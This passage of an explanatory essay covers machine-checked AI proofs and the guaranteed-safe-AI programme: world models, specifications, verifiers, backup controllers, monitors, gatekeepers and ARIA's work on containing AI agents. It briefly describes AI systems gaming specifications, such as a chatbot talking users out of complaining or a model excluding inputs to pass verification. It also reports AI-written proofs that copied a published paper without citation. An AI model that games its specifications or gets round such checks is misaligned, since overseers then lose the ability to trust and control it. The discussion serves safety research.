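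In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed the unforced result as well. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) describes a 79-page paper in which a smooth flow reaches infinite speed without an external force. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released, and nobody outside the team had reported checking the formal statement. If the claim is correct, the argument over the force will matter much less for this problem, though it will still matter for deciding what OpenAI solved in September.

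### What OpenAI's Lean files establish

OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a set of Lean files, which GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify. The files formalise the forced breakdown in all of space and in the repeating box, according to *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026). They also contain an unforced singularity for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

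Anyone can rerun the check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes, but people still have to read the Lean versions of "smooth", "force", "solution" and "finite energy" and compare them with Clay's. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* counts this comparison as part of the independent review, which was incomplete in September. None of the published criticisms discussed here reports a mismatch in the main theorem, but that is weaker evidence than a signed confirmation from outside experts.

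The Lean files don't show that the written paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, illustrate this with a small example. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, so a user could wrongly conclude that the original argument was valid.

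They found similar differences in OpenAI's files. In one lemma, the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order *m* by the derivatives of another function up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper bounds a term involving pressure by an expression in one quantity, while the Lean bound also depends on a second quantity and is proved by a substantially different argument.

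Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean has shown the theorem to be correct. The weaker lemma need not weaken the final theorem, because smooth functions have derivatives of every order and a proof can often use one more derivative. The differences matter to a mathematician who wants to cite a lemma from the paper, because Lean may have checked only a weaker version of it.

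The same article contains a much broader claim, that faithfully translating mathematical prose is in general harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). Such a result concerns a procedure that must work on every possible text, so it gives little reason to doubt that a specialist can compare one Lean theorem with one official statement. It is a better argument against trusting an automatic translator with a whole paper.

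### Ten problems that people marked

Without a formal proof, someone has to read the whole argument. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, organised this kind of reading on a small scale in June 2026. The organisers collected ten problems from researchers in different fields (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each contributor had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked. The organisers first tried the candidate problems on several leading models. They dropped one problem after a model reduced it to a published result, and another after a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

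First Proof tested four systems that used publicly available models. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams had built the other three around existing models. First Proof ran them on its own cloud account, with a 24-hour limit and no human help after the start. These controls are stricter than developers usually accept when they announce their own results.

One system lost a solution to a technical fault, which left 39 to mark. The organisers gave the solutions animal names to hide which system had written them, and recruited 30 referees, three for each problem. Two or three of them read each solution and gave the greatest weight to correctness. The final grades were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "rejected", and the first two counted as a pass.

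Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. On two more, the best solution needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the tenth, a problem in metric geometry. One solution, to a problem about random equations, impressed the referees with an approach different from the contributor's. The models date from spring 2026, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do, but the difficulties of marking are less likely to have changed.

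Some referees asked the editors where one grade ended and the next began. A solution passed if it needed only minor revisions, not major ones, and the difference depended on how much work a repair would take. This was harder to judge because the solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and difficult ones too briefly, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. A referee who can fill such a gap in ten minutes may call it minor, but others will probably call it major.

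Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had already published for a similar one. Several of the solutions copied the earlier paper's phrasing, terminology and even its labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such work would have been flagged for plagiarism. The mathematics was good enough to pass, but a journal would presumably have sent the solutions back.

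A proof checker would have settled the arguments about gaps, but it would not have detected the copying. Someone would also have had to state all ten problems in Lean, and current research often uses objects that Mathlib doesn't define. In the thread about problem 124, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of Clay's prize problems. The conjecture equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, and in November 2025 Mathlib had elliptic curves but neither quantity. An organiser who writes new definitions also needs people to check them, so some of the referees' work would only have moved earlier.

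### What Clay requires, and what people still have to read

Clay requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians before it will consider an award, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. A Lean check can speed up acceptance, but it doesn't replace the waiting period, and the published text must persuade readers even where it differs from the Lean files.

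OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim the prize, so Clay may never have to decide whether to award the full $1 million for a forced singularity. The institute does face a decision over the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, developed with Anthropic's model Claude, as a Lean library of about 17 million lines.

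A day later, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, certified "both the statement and the proof". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several checkers, including two with formal proofs of their own soundness. Like comparator, they ran the checkers on an export that contained no executable code. iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that all 175,187 modules of the library compiled without errors, but some further checks, including a replay of the full export through Lean's official kernel, were still running on 22 November.

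Certifying the statement was comparatively easy because Mathlib already contained a version of it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version, and members of the Lean and Mathlib communities checked that the statement agreed with the accepted definition. *Hindustan Times* still wrote on 25 November that nobody outside the team had reported confirming the statement, but the joint certificate covers that point. To know that the theorem was true, people had to read only a short statement and the definitions behind it, not 17 million lines. Other mathematicians had written that statement and those definitions for other purposes and had no reason to bias them in Alpöge's favour.

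By early December, Clay had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also said that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete, and that he expected people to need time to understand the proof. So he seems to treat a machine check as necessary evidence, but not as enough reason to award the prize immediately.

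The Riemann case went smoothly on this point because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis says and that it is the right question. For problem 124, Lean had checked a statement that matched words Erdős had published but probably not the question he meant. Bloom could clear that up in an afternoon because he knew the earlier paper. For Navier–Stokes, everyone can see that statement C allows a force. The disagreement is over whether Clay should have counted that version as a solution, and further checking in Lean would not help settle it.

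A proof checker therefore saves people most of the reading, but they still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem, which can take more than knowledge of Lean. A Lean expert can confirm that a definition of smoothness is the usual one. It took a historian of Erdős's problems to spot the missing restriction on powers in problem 124, and reviewers recruited only for their skill in Lean would probably have missed it. Only people who work on fluids can judge how relevant a breakdown with a force is to the case without one.

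## What would a safety challenge have to write down in place of the theorem?

Bloom could consult an earlier paper about what problem 124 meant, but the organiser of a safety challenge would have no such paper. The organiser would also have to describe the surroundings in which the AI system will run, which no mathematics contest requires. Whether a controller for a car or a reservoir is safe depends on the traffic or the weather. "This controller is safe" can't become a theorem until someone has written down how the surroundings can behave and which outcomes are acceptable.

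*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan for doing this. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. For example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers of the riskiest systems to supply a safety guarantee that states its assumptions about the world.

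### World model, specification and verifier

The plan has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version:

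- A *policy* π, which represents the AI system, takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- A *world model* *m* takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A *specification* ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
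- A *verifier* computes or estimates that number.

The system qualifies if the number falls in a range that people have agreed to permit. For example, the number could be the probability of a fatal crash within a year, and the permitted range could be anything below one in a million.

The world model returns a set of distributions because modellers often don't know the probabilities. For example, they may know that between 0 and 5 units of water will flow into a tank, but not how likely each amount is. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every distribution in the set.

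Without a world model, a proof can only cover the system's inputs and outputs. One could prove that a medical program never recommends more than 50 milligrams of a drug, but not that it never harms a patient. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check it or its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues think it may be easier to write a readable model of the world than to understand the system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

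Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none at all, through simulators that nobody can interpret, to causal models that human experts have fully audited and models verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges, through handwritten rules for a few limited properties, to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Proofs that only a machine can check rank just below those, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider them sufficient.

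Lean's kernel could therefore do much of the verifier's work.

### From a proof to a safe system

Let *C* be the controller, *M* the world model and φ the specification. A proof checker can establish that

*C* in *M* satisfies φ.

This means that φ holds for every sequence of events that *M* allows while *C* is in control. What people want is that

*C* in the real world satisfies *I*,

where *I* is the intention of the people who rely on the system. Three conditions have to hold before anyone can conclude the second claim from the first:

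1. *M* covers every real behaviour that matters. For anything that can happen in the real world with *C* in control, *M* must allow a sequence of events that agrees with it on everything φ mentions.
2. φ implies *I*. The people who rely on the system must be willing to accept any sequence of events that satisfies φ.
3. The deployed system is the verified one.

Anything the deployed system might do is something *C* does in the real world, because the deployed system is the one that was verified. *M* covers that behavior, so the proof applies and φ holds. Since φ implies *I*, people get what they wanted. If any of these conditions fails, the proof is still valid, but nobody can infer from it that the system is safe.

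A checker can't establish these conditions on its own, because each requires a formal text to match the world or people's intentions. Software can help with the third condition by comparing, bit by bit, the program installed on a machine with the verified program. Such a comparison can't confirm that the sensors, chips and wiring match their descriptions.

Only faithfulness, the condition that φ implies *I*, has a counterpart in mathematics. A theorem doesn't require a model of its surroundings and isn't installed in a machine. Clay can judge a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations without asking how well they describe real water, but the owner of a dam would need to know that too.

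The safety version is easier in one respect, because φ only has to imply *I* and may be stricter, whereas a faithful formal statement of a mathematical problem must mean the same as the problem in words. If a robot is safe one metre away from people, a specification that keeps it two metres away is also fine. Dalrymple and colleagues call such specifications conservative, meaning sufficient for safety but not necessary. But if the specification is too strict, no useful system can meet it.

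The coverage condition also rules out the vacuous theorems found in some benchmarks. A world model with contradictory assumptions allows no events, so it can't cover the real ones.

### A tank with a drain

In an invented example, a tank holds 100 units of water. At most 5 units flow in during each time step. A drain removes 8 units in every step that begins with the level at 90 or more. The world model consists of the inflow limit and the arithmetic of filling and draining. The controller is the rule for the drain, and the specification is that the tank never overflows.

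Suppose a step begins with the level at or below 95. If the level is below 90, the drain stays shut and at most 5 units flow in, so the level remains below 95. If the level is between 90 and 95, at most 5 units flow in and 8 flow out, so it ends at 92 or lower. Either way, the next step also begins at or below 95, and so does every step after it. Even if all the water in a step arrives before any drains, the level reaches at most 95 + 5 = 100, which the tank can just hold.

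In Lean, the argument for a single step looks like this, with levels in whole units:

```lean
theorem tank_step (x i : ℤ) (hx : x ≤ 95) (hi : i ≤ 5) :
    x + i - (if 90 ≤ x then 8 else 0) ≤ 95 := by
  split <;> omega
```

*x* is the level and *i* is the inflow. The instruction `split` separates the case where the drain runs from the case where it doesn't, and `omega` does the arithmetic. The assumption `hi` limits the inflow. The kernel checks that the conclusion follows from this assumption, but it can't check whether the real inflow stays within the limit.

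Now suppose heavy rain raises the real inflow to 12. A tank that starts at 50 rises to 62, 74, 86 and 98. The drain opens only then, and it removes 8 units while another 12 arrive. The level reaches 102 and the tank overflows in the fifth step. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the model didn't cover an inflow of 12.

A different controller could leave the drain open all the time. The drain can remove 8 units a step and no more than 5 flow in, so the tank empties and stays empty. This controller meets the specification because the tank never overflows, but it is useless to a town that relies on the tank for water. The sorting program that returns an empty list has the same flaw.

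The organiser could add a requirement that once the level has reached 82, it must not fall below 82 again. The original rule meets this requirement because it drains 8 units only when the level is 90 or more, while the permanently open drain fails it. But the model also omits anyone drawing water from the tank. If the town takes 10 units a step, the level will eventually fall below 82 whatever the drain does.

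The third condition can fail through a typing error. If a technician enters 98 instead of 90 as the level at which the drain opens, a tank at 97 can rise to 102 with a normal inflow.

### Defining harm

Many of the things people want AI systems to avoid have no obvious definition, unlike overflow. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point for defining harm. Whoever writes the specification gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and chooses a default value that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome valued below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one.

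Suppose a robot delivers a parcel a day late. It has harmed the customer if the default is delivery on time, but not if the default is no delivery. The definition of harm is precise, but someone has to choose the default, and that choice is moral or legal rather than mathematical. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that applying the definition in a realistic world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

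A measure that usually goes along with harm may be easier to write down than harm itself, but it can stop working once a system optimises for it. For example, a chatbot required to receive few complaints could meet the requirement by talking people out of complaining. A more capable system is more likely to find such a gap, so its specification has to be more accurate.

Learning the specification from data about people's choices avoids writing it by hand, but even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences. The learned model is also usually hard to interpret, so people can't easily check it.

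It often helps to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than of each part. Nobody has a formal definition of when an image shows a pedestrian, so engineers can't write a complete specification for the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians, but they can specify that the car must not hit anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to find situations in which two candidate specifications disagree, so that people can decide which one they meant. This seems promising because people are often better at judging a concrete case than at reading a formula, though it won't reveal a mistake that both specifications share.

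### The case for provable safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, is to prove that AI systems meet human requirements. In their view, an AGI's calculations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so society could set formal limits on actions and require a proof that each action an AI recommends is safe, even if nobody understands the AI. They expect AI to make such proofs routine.

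In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an early demonstration in which researchers used an automated tool to turn an algorithm that an AI model had learned into readable Python code. They proved in Dafny, a language for verified software, that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the model's training data. Tegmark called it a toy example. Everyone agrees on what addition is, so the demonstration tested the extraction and the proof but not the writing of a specification. He also proposed making it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

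Tegmark and Omohundro also propose several much narrower tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues consider them easy targets that need no complex specification or world model. A proof checker could answer only some of the questions in each task.

| Task | What a checker could verify | What people would still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials | No input makes the login program open a session without them | The hardware runs the program correctly, and no one has stolen the credentials |
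| A DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens | The software refuses every sequence that matches a fixed rule | The rule covers every sequence that matters |
| AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time | The chip's logic stops without a valid location signal, or after a set count | No one can fake the signal or tamper with the clock |
| AI chips with a remote off switch | The chip's logic always obeys a valid command to stop | The command reaches the chip |
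| Sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them | The circuit erases the keys once it registers tampering | The circuit registers every kind of tampering |

A machine can check more of the answer to the login task than to any other, because nearly everything the task concerns happens inside a program. It can check the least for tamper detection, where the difficulty lies in the physical ways someone might open or damage the device.

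The DNA task could be easy or extremely hard, depending on the rule. Ordinary software can compare a sequence with a fixed list. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI system verifies that the risk of harm from a new sequence stays below a set bound. This requires a model of how molecular structure causes disease. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals in this area ask for something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and pointed out that nobody knows what much of human RNA does.

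### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that the physical world is too messy for such guarantees, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the current state of everything relevant. Dickson accepts that formal verification works for software, and uses the Perseverance mission to Mars to show its limits. Engineers could guarantee that the lander's onboard software matched its design, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software.

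*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes an earlier version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This is probably the least serious difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that existing theories are reliable within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. They acknowledge a more practical problem: even with a perfect theory of physics, we would need detailed facts about human cells to determine whether a molecule is toxic.

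Nora Ammann, another of the paper's 17 contributors, answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that every model is imperfect, but argues that the model has to be accurate, not exact. For example, it can put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. In formal methods, a sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Such a model also needs less data about the starting state, because it doesn't have to predict exactly what follows.

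The tank shows the drawback of this caution. If the model allows an inflow of up to 12, a drain that removes 8 units can't prevent an overflow, but one that removes 12 units and opens at 88 can. If the level is below 88, it rises to less than 100, and if it is 88 or higher, it can't rise. The owner pays for a larger drain and gets a guarantee that holds in heavier rain. If the model sets no limit on inflow, no drain is large enough and nobody can prove anything useful.

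The dispute is largely about whether people can find models broad enough to cover reality but narrow enough to allow useful proofs. A commenter on Ammann's post called the claim that this is feasible "risible". Ammann cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But she notes that nobody had certified how far the simulation could be wrong, so the robot is evidence that people can find useful models, but not that they can find sound ones.

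People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a range of possible behaviour for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. This might work for a self-driving car. Engineers could model pedestrians as able to move in any direction up to a certain speed, and prove that the car can always stop in time. But another reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone would do this for human psychology, to prove that an AI system won't exploit it. If the model allowed a chatbot's users to react to any sentence in any way, it would include disastrous reactions to harmless sentences, and no chatbot would pass. A narrower model would need a theory of persuasion that nobody has.

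Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself need a good understanding of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI's understanding might be in a form that people can't audit. Its plan also has to work only once, whereas a world model for a safety guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong.

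### Probabilities, short periods and backups

Martínez Suñé, a researcher in formal verification, notes that a specification can include a probability of harm. For example, a guarantee might be that a certain temperature has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding its limit. Martínez Suñé therefore called it inaccurate for Dickson to write that supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly believe they can prove failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world. Ammann adds a weaker kind of guarantee, in which the verifier's estimate is certain to approach the true value if it runs for long enough, though nobody knows how close it is at any given moment.

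The calculation can also account for uncertainty about the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a proof covers *n* steps and the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each one, the system will meet its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the inflow to the tank has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding 5 units in any step, the proof has a 99 percent chance of applying throughout ten steps, but only about a 37 percent chance over a thousand. The formula also requires the risk to stay below ε regardless of what happened in earlier steps. Rain violates this requirement because one heavy inflow makes another more likely. The value of ε has to come from measurements or expert opinion, so the guarantee still depends on the kind of evidence it was supposed to improve on.

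The formula favours guarantees that cover short periods. Dickson doubted that such guarantees would be very useful, but Ammann argues that they can achieve a lot when combined with a simple backup controller. An AI system runs the process, and the verifier only has to show that the backup could still restore safety if it took over a step or two later.

In the tank example, an AI system could operate the drain in any way while the level was at or below 90, because one step could raise the level to 95 at most. Above 90, the original rule would take over. Nobody would have to prove anything about the AI system, which might be a large neural network. The design is attractive for machines that have a safe fallback. It helps less with an AI system that gives advice, because a backup can't undo advice already given.

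Ammann also recommends a monitor that switches to the backup when something happens that the model doesn't allow. The commenter who called sound models risible thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed", but it is unfair to the proposal, because the guarantee only ever applied within the model and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. A monitor can also act too late. In the tank, an inflow of 12 when the level is 89 causes an overflow in the same step.

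In a comment under Dickson's post, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions, because he expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics and attackers to become much more powerful. His forecast about mathematics has held up well, as PutnamBench and the Riemann proof show. This progress makes verification easier, but it doesn't make estimates of the inflow more accurate.

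Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An explicit assumption can still be wrong, but a regulator or rival can find and challenge it. This may be the best reason to write a world model even where nobody expects a complete proof.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest practical test of these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, with a "gatekeeper" checking its outputs. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

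In November 2025 the programme stopped selecting a team to receive £18 million for developing specialised AI, and the money went to mathematical tools instead. Dalrymple explained in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

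Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes in the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She doesn't mention the difficulty of modelling the physical world, so the change is not an admission that Dickson was right. The programme still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, but for now it is working in areas where his objection is weakest.

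According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million by early December 2026. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA was still accepting proposals from more teams, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits the cybersecurity problem to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires", and argues that this suits formal proof because engineers can in principle describe all such attacks. This narrow scope comes close to satisfying the coverage condition, but it excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. The call also estimates that purely digital attacks account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of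 the damage to other defences.

### How ARIA judges a specification

In its call, ARIA asks reviewers to consider how precise and complete the specification is, how realistic the threat model is, and how clearly the team has stated what it left unproved, but it doesn't give specifications a numerical score. A threat model describes what an attacker can do, so it serves as part of the world model. Applicants must also explain how they will ensure that "the claim being proved is the claim that matters in practice". ARIA rules out projects whose claims are vague or inflated.

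The projects work in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building a component and verifying it against a declared specification and threat model, and an independent red team can watch throughout. The red team then attacks the component for a week. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and choose their next target.

ARIA set up the red team because, as the call acknowledges, a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and the trusted software may rest on assumptions that fail in use. A successful attack on a correctly verified component would show that one of these faults was present. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the red team has only a week and real attackers have no time limit. Researchers have begun to measure how often specifications for verified software are wrong.

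In one of ARIA's example targets, a team would prove that everything an AI system produces, including commands to other software, passes through a fixed series of checks before it has any effect. This claim is precise but narrow. The proof would not cover whether the checks are any good, so a series of checks that approved everything would meet the specification. ARIA acknowledges this by describing the claim as structural. The proof can still be valuable because it rules out a way around the checks.

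In the revised thesis, writing specifications is a research problem in its own right. Ammann writes that as machines take over the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It is also funding research on how the people affected by a system can agree on acceptable risks, which experts in Lean or water tanks cannot decide for them.

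The thesis also discusses the condition that the deployed system must be the verified one. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe that it applies to the product on sale. Ammann lists this as unfinished work, and it becomes harder when the company wants to keep the product's details secret. ARIA requires teams in the cybersecurity projects to publish their specifications and proofs, so that outsiders can look for mistakes that the builders, reviewers and red team have missed.

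## What have verified-software benchmarks shown about checking a specification?

ARIA's reviewers and red teams judge specifications one at a time. Other researchers have tried to measure specification adequacy across hundreds of ordinary programs, which are an intermediate case between theorems and AI safety. A program is already a formal text, so proving something about it doesn't require modeling a physical system such as rainfall. But its requirements start in ordinary language that is less carefully worded than an olympiad problem.

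*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) begins with a sorting program that meets the specification "the output is in increasing order" by returning an empty list. Its test collection includes 182 small Dafny programs whose specifications deliberately disagree with their descriptions. Dafny verifies all 182, but the people who built the examples made sure they would pass, so this result is not a measured failure rate. In 62 cases they changed only the description, which Dafny does not check.

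### Testing a specification like a program

A program's specification usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition describes the correct outputs for each input. Either part can be too strict or too lenient.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives four faulty specifications for one example task, each with a test that exposes the fault. The task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or to return −1 if the number isn't there.

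| Fault in the specification | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the last | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| The precondition doesn't require a sorted list | It accepts the invalid list 3, 2, 3 |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects −1 when 24 is missing from the list |
| The postcondition allows any position of the number | It accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

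Agarwal and colleagues built 581 tasks of this kind from problems on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. An AI model reads the problem and writes a specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A test harness then checks the specification against an average of 234 tests. A specification is a logical formula and normally can't be run, so the harness first tries to prove that the formula accepts or rejects each test. If that fails, it translates the formula into ordinary Rust code and runs it.

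The official Codeforces tests are valid inputs with correct outputs, so they can only catch specifications that are too strict. To catch lenient ones, Agarwal and colleagues used "hacks", which are inputs that contestants design to break a rival's accepted program. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, the precondition must reject it. If the input is valid and the program gives a wrong answer, the postcondition must reject that answer.

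Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 percent of tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1 percent. The best open model scored 25.5 percent, but open models failed many tasks because of syntax errors, so their scores partly measure their ability to write valid Verus code. Newer models would probably score higher.

Without the tests for leniency, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77 percent instead of 58. An organiser who checks only that specifications accept good behaviour will miss many that also accept bad behaviour. The model could often solve problems that it couldn't specify. When Agarwal and colleagues asked it for ordinary Python programs for 187 problems it had specified incorrectly, it solved 153. When it judged its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191.

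The value of these tests depends on Codeforces, which can judge whether any input is valid and any output correct, and on contestants who have a reason to look for failures. A new safety property would have neither at first. A red team could supply the attacks, but someone would still have to judge each outcome. That is easy when a tank overflows but much harder when a chatbot may have manipulated someone, because reasonable judges will disagree. Even a large set of tests is only a sample, so a specification that passes them all can still permit something terrible that nobody tried.

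### Proving that a specification covers the requirement

A proof can replace the sample of tests if someone has already formally stated what the specification must guarantee. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in VeriCodeBench, a set of 400 problems divided equally among C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, people wrote a list of target clauses that the AI model never sees. The model reads the requirement in words, writes its own specification and then writes a program that must be verified against it.

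An automated prover compares the model's specification with the target clauses. For postconditions, the model's guarantees must imply each target. If one target for a sorting program is that the output contains the same entries as the input, a specification that requires only increasing order doesn't imply it and loses credit. For preconditions, the targets must imply each of the model's assumptions, so that a model can't make its task easier by excluding inputs. If the target allows lists of any length, a model that assumes at least one entry gets no credit for that assumption.

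A problem counts as solved only if the specification implies every target and the program verifies. The first condition rules out guarantees that are always true, which are easy to meet but imply none of the targets that matter. Verification is also needed because a self-contradictory guarantee implies every target, although no program that finishes can meet it.

However, the published scoring formula seems to leave a gap. It counts a target precondition as covered if the precondition implies some of the model's assumptions, even if not all. A model could assume both that *n* is at least 0, as the target does, and that *n* equals 7. It would get credit for the first assumption, and because of the second, the program would only have to handle 7. The program would pass unless the software catches this separately.

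Qian and colleagues tested four language models and found that writing the specification remained a major bottleneck, and that a more sophisticated specification doesn't necessarily make verification more likely to succeed. The second finding is plausible because a fuller specification gives the model more to prove. For the same reason, rewarding a system only for verified programs can encourage incomplete specifications.

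VeriCodeBench comes closest to testing the condition that a safety specification φ must imply the intention *I*. But the comparison works only because people first wrote target clauses to represent *I*. If the organiser of a safety challenge had a complete list of such clauses, that list would be the specification and entrants wouldn't need to write one. A partial list could still be useful. For example, the owner of a water tank can require every acceptable specification to imply "the tank never overflows" without knowing everything else the specification should contain.

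### Perfect scores and faulty references

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, use a toy example to show how much a bad precondition can hide. The program must take any whole number *x* and return any larger number *y*. They wrote several specifications and tested each on six correct outputs, six wrong outputs and three inputs the program must handle (−1, 0 and 1).

| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
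|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| None | *y* ≥ *x* | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| None | *y* = *x* + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| *x* > 0 | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Never true | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The specification in the last row scores perfectly on its outputs but accepts no input. Like a vacuous theorem, it requires nothing, so every program would verify against it. The postcondition *y* = *x* + 1 scores badly on correct outputs, but any program that meets it also meets the requirement, so its strictness would be acceptable in a safety challenge.

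Nair and colleagues wrote these specifications themselves to test their measures, but did not find out how often AI models write such a precondition. Less extreme preconditions of this kind seem likely wherever entrants choose their own assumptions. For example, a proof that a car is safe on dry, empty roads has much the same fault as the specification in the fourth row.

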